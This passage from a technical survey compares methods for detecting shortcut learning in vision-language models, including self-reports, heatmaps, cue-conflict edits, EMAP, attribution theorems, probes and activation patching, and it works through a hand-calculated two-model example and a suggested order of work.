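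The gap overstates how badly the models judge their own dependence. A model that has not seen the poster may expect its answer to change but not know what the new answer will be, so its current answer can still be its best guess. The prompt also told models that repeating the answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Without this line, the two models tested predicted changes for 32% of film questions, up from 10%.

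The question about sufficiency avoids the first problem because the model doesn't have to name a new answer. The models called the input insufficient for only 12% of film questions, and they flagged 14% of the cases in which the answer later changed. These warnings were weak predictors of a change, since answers changed after 78% of them, compared with 70% of all film questions. This is better evidence that the models overestimate how often one input is enough to answer a question.

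Reports about answers already given had a similar bias. After answering with both the plot and the poster, models reported in 49% of cases that the plot alone would have produced the same answer and the poster alone would not. This was true in only 26% of cases. They reported needing both inputs in 14% of cases, but needed both in 38%.

The driving task gave a more favourable result. Annotators had marked which cameras showed the evidence, and when a model's report singled out one set of cameras, that set was correct 97% of the time. Removing inputs and checking whether the answer changed identified the correct set 87% of the time. But the question often indicates which camera should matter, so a model can name the right one even if its answer didn't depend on it. The task also has only 55 questions.

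Asking the model for a report can change its answer, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the same prompt on both sides. The large gap remained. Their method tests claims about whole inputs, so, like MM-SHAP, it does not identify the cue within an input. *OmniTrace* (2026) makes a finer comparison and finds that the sources its attribution method selects affect the output more than the sources the model itself cites.

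### Finding a cue nobody suspected

A targeted behavioural probe tests only the cue that the researcher thought to change. Someone who edits backgrounds will not discover that a model relies on a photographer's watermark. A heatmap covers the whole image, so it can suggest a cue that the researcher had not considered.

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports that in 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues identified a watermark shortcut in Pascal VOC, a standard photograph collection. The watermark appeared in only about a fifth of the images concerned. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes how researchers found such shortcuts without knowing the cue in advance, by grouping similar heatmaps and looking for recurring patterns.

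Combining many heatmaps can reveal a cue while its effect on accuracy is still small. In an experiment in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps*, a classifier learned to tell zebras from horses using training images, some of which had a watermark. When 25% of them had it, accuracy differed by 3.6 points between test images with and without the watermark, but the watermark already ranked between second and third of 12 image segments by average attribution. The researchers had defined the watermark as a segment beforehand, so a tester who did not know about it would have needed segments that happened to isolate it.

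A researcher who finds a possible cue in a heatmap can test that cue by changing the input. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) does this for hallucinated objects in VLMs. Its method searches for the regions that most support a false answer, then removes a few of them to see whether the model then answers correctly. A suitable control would be to remove equally large regions with low attribution.

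## The methods applied to the same case

The studies above used different models, data and tasks, so they do not show how the methods would differ on a single case. To show this, the example below uses two invented models with rules simple enough to calculate every result by hand.

### Two cues and two models

Suppose both models answer the question "Is there a microwave?" about pictures that contain no microwave, so "yes" is always wrong. The scene cue *S* is a kitchen in the picture, and the text cue *T* is a sentence about cooking in the prompt. Model A says "yes" if either cue is present, while model B says "yes" only if both are. Both models also encode a third cue, *U*, a tiled floor, but neither uses it. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the answers are:

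| Cues present | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| *S* and *T* | 1 | 1 |
| *S* only | 1 | 0 |
| *T* only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

A researcher starts from an input with all three cues, to which both models say "yes", and applies each method:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove *S* from the picture | Still "yes" | Changes to "no" |
| Remove *U* from the picture | Still "yes" | Still "yes" |
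| Withhold the whole picture | Still "yes" | Changes to "no" |
| Disable the pathway that carries *S* | Still "yes" | Changes to "no" |
| Train linear probes | Recover *S*, *T* and *U* | Recover *S*, *T* and *U* |
| Compute Shapley values for *S*, *T* and *U* | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |

Removing *S* alone does not reveal its role in model A, because *T* is enough to keep the answer at "yes". Disabling the pathway for *S* fails to reveal it for the same reason, as happens in networks with backup components. Adding *S* to an input with neither cue reverses the pattern, changing A's answer to "yes" and leaving B's at "no". A model's measured reliance on *S* therefore depends on whether *T* is present during the test.

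The linear probes correctly show that both models encode all three cues, but they do not separate *U* from the cues that matter. The Shapley values do separate *U*, but they are the same for both models. The value for *S* is its average effect when it joins before *T* and after *T*:

$$\phi_S^A=\tfrac12\big[(1-0)+(1-1)\big]=\tfrac12,\qquad \phi_S^B=\tfrac12\big[(0-0)+(1-0)\big]=\tfrac12$$

In A, the whole effect comes when *S* joins first. In B, it comes when *S* joins second. Averaging hides this difference.

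The attribution values also depend on the baseline. The calculation above compares the input with one that has neither cue. If the baseline is instead the average output over all four combinations, *S* and *T* get ⅛ each in A and ⅜ each in B. A's values are smaller because it outputs "yes" more often, so its average is closer to "yes". The text's share of the total is still 50% in both models.

Testing all four combinations of *S* and *T* separates the models. The interaction between the cues is

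$$I=f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)$$

where the first number in each bracket stands for *S* and the second for *T*. For A, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which means that one cue can replace the other. For B, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which means that each cue needs the other. Ordinary data may not contain all four combinations. If every picture of a kitchen came with a sentence about cooking, and no other picture did, A and B would give identical answers throughout, and only edited inputs could tell them apart.

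The number of combinations doubles with each added cue. With ten cues, researchers would need 1,024 versions of every picture, so they have to choose which cues to vary together.

### Measuring interaction between image and text

In the example, *S* is in the image and *T* is in the text, so telling the models apart requires measuring how the two inputs interact. Kibria and colleagues found that attention-based explanations often fail to capture such interactions fully.

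Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, proposed a direct test called EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection). It replaces a model's scores with the closest scores that a sum of one text-only function and one image-only function could produce. The researcher runs the model on every text *t* paired with every image *v* in a set of *N* examples, then computes

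$$\hat f(t_i,v_i)=\frac1N\sum_j f(t_i,v_j)+\frac1N\sum_j f(t_j,v_i)-\frac1{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j,v_k)$$

The first term is the text's average score over all images, the second is the image's average score over all texts, and the third is the overall average. If accuracy falls when the scores computed from these terms replace the originals, interaction between image and text was helping the model.

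For the two invented models, suppose that half the pictures show a kitchen and half the prompts mention cooking. With both cues present, the EMAP score is 1 + 1 − ¾ = 1.25 for A and ½ + ½ − ¼ = 0.75 for B. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Cues present | A | A after EMAP | B | B after EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

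If any score above 0.5 counts as "yes", EMAP changes none of the answers. A researcher who compared only accuracy would find no drop for either model and could conclude that neither benefits from interaction. But EMAP changes every score by 0.25, always in opposite directions for A and B.

Hessel and Lee point out that additive models can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes/no rules for two binary cues. The other two rules depend on whether the cues agree. Checking a caption against a picture has this form, since the caption "dog" is right for a picture of a dog and wrong for a picture of a cat, while the caption "cat" is the reverse. With three binary features in each input, additive models could not perfectly fit any of more than 5 million randomly generated rules.

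On real data, EMAP lowered LXMERT's accuracy on VQA v2 from 70.3% to 40.5%, so the model did combine the image with the question. But EMAP caused almost no loss on six of seven tasks built from social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. On one sentiment task, a model able to use interactions between image and text scored 80.9%, compared with 76.1% for a linear model. It still scored 80.7% after EMAP, so its advantage must have come mostly from better use of each input separately.

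EMAP's main drawback is the number of runs it needs, which is 250,000 for 500 examples. Many of the mismatched pairs are strange, such as a question about a racket paired with a picture of a bathroom. A drop after EMAP does not rule out a shortcut, because a shortcut can combine image and text, as three of the shortcuts in VQA-VS do.

### Limits of attribution in theory

A and B have identical Shapley values because *S* and *T* are interchangeable in both models, and adding the two cues raises each model's score from 0 to 1. Any other method that divides this rise between the cues and gives interchangeable cues equal shares must also assign one half to each.

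In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a broader result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the model's score minus its average score on the baseline inputs. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

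Suppose a researcher uses a feature's attribution to decide whether small changes to that feature affect the output. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting an effect that exists, and specificity the chance of reporting no effect when there is none, each for the least favourable model. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, the theorem gives

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

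Tossing a coin achieves the same total.

Attribution depends on a distant baseline, so it can fail to show how small changes near the actual picture affect the score. For example, a model might have one feature, the brightness of a watermark, and give a score of 0.1 to a baseline with no watermark. If the score is 0.9 at the picture's brightness and at nearby levels, the attribution is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although small changes to the watermark have no effect. If the score is instead 0.1 at the picture's exact brightness but rises steeply around it, the attribution is zero, although small changes have a large effect.

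The theorem requires a baseline outside the range of changes in question, so it does not cover removing the watermark completely. It also assumes continuous features, or discrete ones with more than a few values. The microwave example does address complete removal, and shows that attribution can fail to predict its effect when there are two cues.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight datasets. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but not on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, which may make attribution look worse than it would for a whole watermark or object.

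Their remedy is to change the feature and run the model repeatedly. If *n* random changes are spread over a range of width δ, the chance of detecting an effect of size ε is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

where *L* is the steepest slope the model can have. If the fraction is 0.1, 22 runs give a 90% chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, and the researchers estimate about 20,000 runs for ten pixels. Direct testing is therefore practical mainly for a cue that somebody has already named.

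*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of collinear features, which vary together in the data, can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This matters for shortcut learning because a shortcut and the proper evidence usually vary together in training.

### Behavioural tests, linear probes and patching on one failure

In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) applied several of these methods to one real failure. The study shows what each method adds, although the failure is not itself a shortcut. A model sees a grid of cards, each listing facts about an item, including its cost, weight, colour, type and compatible items. In the harder versions, it has to choose the only set of three compatible items that fits the budgets and satisfies the colour and type rules.

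The first behavioural test measured how well Qwen2.5-VL-3B could read the cards. With the whole grid in view, the model answered every question about the individual cards correctly for 362 of 400 eight-card grids, but it chose a valid set for only 21 of those 362. Finding the right cards was not the main obstacle either. When the prompt described the three cards to find, Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified all three 97.5% of the time, but it solved the original task only 12% of the time.

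The researchers then kept only one kind of constraint at a time. This also made more answers acceptable, as they acknowledge. There are 56 ways to choose three cards from eight, so the average number of valid choices gives the accuracy expected from guessing:

| Constraints in force | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and type | 95% | 65% |
| Cost and weight | 50% | 27% |
| Compatibility | 30% | 6% |
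| All of them | 13% | 2% |

Much of the high score for colour and type therefore comes from an easy test. The model still did better than guessing under every condition.

Dai and colleagues also used linear probes to predict, from the activation at the last token of the prompt, whether a given card belonged to the valid set. They used the same ranking score as Mann and colleagues, for which chance is 0.5. With eight cards, the averages for four models were 0.69–0.73. Linear probes that predicted whether the model would answer correctly scored only 0.52–0.61. The activations thus carry some information about the solution, but a modest score on individual cards does not mean that the model has found the full set.

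For activation patching, the researchers changed one card outside the solution into a decoy that had a low cost and weight and the required colour but no compatible items. They kept the pairs of grids for which the model was right without the decoy and wrong with it. In the run with the decoy, they then replaced the activations for the whole prompt at one layer with those from the run without it. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B and four-card grids, replacement at the first layer restored the right answer in 96% of 99 pairs. Using activations from an unrelated grid did not restore it in any pair. Replacement worked in 88% of pairs at layer 24, counting from zero, but in 3% at layer 27.

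The 96% is almost guaranteed, because replacing the whole prompt at the first layer is almost the same as giving the model the original grid. The drop after layer 24 is more informative, because it suggests that by layer 27 the answer no longer depends much on the prompt's activations. The drop does not show where the original error occurs, and the researchers do not claim that it does.

The selection of pairs also limits what patching can explain. In the main set of 1,000 four-card pairs, the decoy changed 145 answers from right to wrong and 78 from wrong to right, so some of the 145 may have changed because the model is sensitive to any edit. In another 481 pairs, the model was wrong with and without the decoy, and patching did not cover those failures.

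The linear probes and patching pointed to partly different layers. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the researchers chose the layer that best predicted correctness on each of 25 splits of the four-card data. In 10 splits, this was the output of layer 27 or a later layer, where patching had almost no effect. The comparison is rough because the two methods used different sets of grids, but it is another reason not to assume that the layer with the most readable information is the place to intervene.

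Two further behavioural tests gave the best evidence about the cause. In one, the model wrote down the facts on the cards and an ordinary program used them to choose the items. With eight cards, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success rate from 12% to 97%, so that model can extract the facts it needs and its difficulty is mainly in combining them. Gemma-3-4B's success rate fell from 10% to 0.5% because it usually left out some of the cards.

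In the other test, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct reasoned in writing before answering, and its success rate on 195 eight-card grids rose from 6% to 48%. Dai and colleagues interpret the other 52% as a continuing failure to combine the facts. However, only 104 of the responses contained a readable list of items. If only readable responses could count as valid, 94 of those 104 lists were right, and most of the failures were missing answers rather than bad choices.

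### Comparing the methods

In this table, a false alarm means the method suggests a shortcut the model does not use, and a miss means the method fails to detect one the model uses.

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Must a cue be named first? | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind test | Can the model answer without the image? | Inputs and outputs | No | A guessable question on which the model does use the image | A shortcut within the image, such as the background |
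| Cue-conflict edit | Does the answer follow this cue? | Inputs and outputs | Yes | Poor perception or traces of the edit | A cue with a substitute, such as *S* in model A |
| Masking | Does the output depend on this region? | Inputs and outputs, preferably scores | No | The mask itself changes the answer | Another region supplies the same evidence |
| Changed wording or instruction | Does the answer follow the meaning of the text? | Inputs and outputs | Partly, since the tester chooses the change | The edit changes the correct answer by accident | A model that ignores the text looks robust to paraphrases |
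| Linear probe | Can a simple classifier recover the cue? | Activations and labelled examples | Yes | The model encodes the cue but does not use it, as with *U* | The cue is at another token or in a form the classifier cannot read |
| Internal ablation or patching | Does the answer depend on this part of the network? | Control over activations | Yes, to interpret the result | General damage to the network | A backup component takes over |
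| Attribution | Which parts of the input contributed to this output? | Gradients, attention weights or many runs | No | A conspicuous object that the model does not use | A cue missing from the image, or one that works only in combination |

The methods work better together. Liao and colleagues, for example, found their three regimes by combining a blind test with a linear probe and steering.

### An order of work

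A researcher can use the methods that need no named cue to find candidates, and then use the more specific ones to test them.

1. Suggest a cue. Count which words and objects predict the answers in the data, run a blind test, and look for regions that recur across many heatmaps or groups of errors. None of these results establishes that the model uses the cue.
2. Test the cue with a matched edit. Use the cue-conflict design, with its matched control. If nothing changes, look for a second cue that could be a substitute and test all four combinations. In the microwave example, a researcher who stopped after removing the kitchen would have cleared model A by mistake.
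3. Localise the effect, if somebody needs to repair the model or understand its mechanism. The edited and control inputs from the second step can serve as the two runs for activation patching, provided that the model answers them differently. Linear probes can suggest where to look, and activations from unrelated inputs and randomly chosen components provide controls. A user who only wants to choose between two models can skip this step.
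4. Check the finding on unedited data. Collect ordinary examples in which the cue and the correct answer disagree, verify their labels, and see whether models with higher reliance make more errors on them. Also estimate how often such examples occur. Suppose that 30% of pictures without a microwave show a kitchen, and that 20% of prompts mention cooking, independently of the picture. Model A will wrongly say "yes" to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44% of them, but model B to only 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. Edited pictures alone can give a poor estimate of such rates, as Mohammad and Younis found with new COCO photographs.
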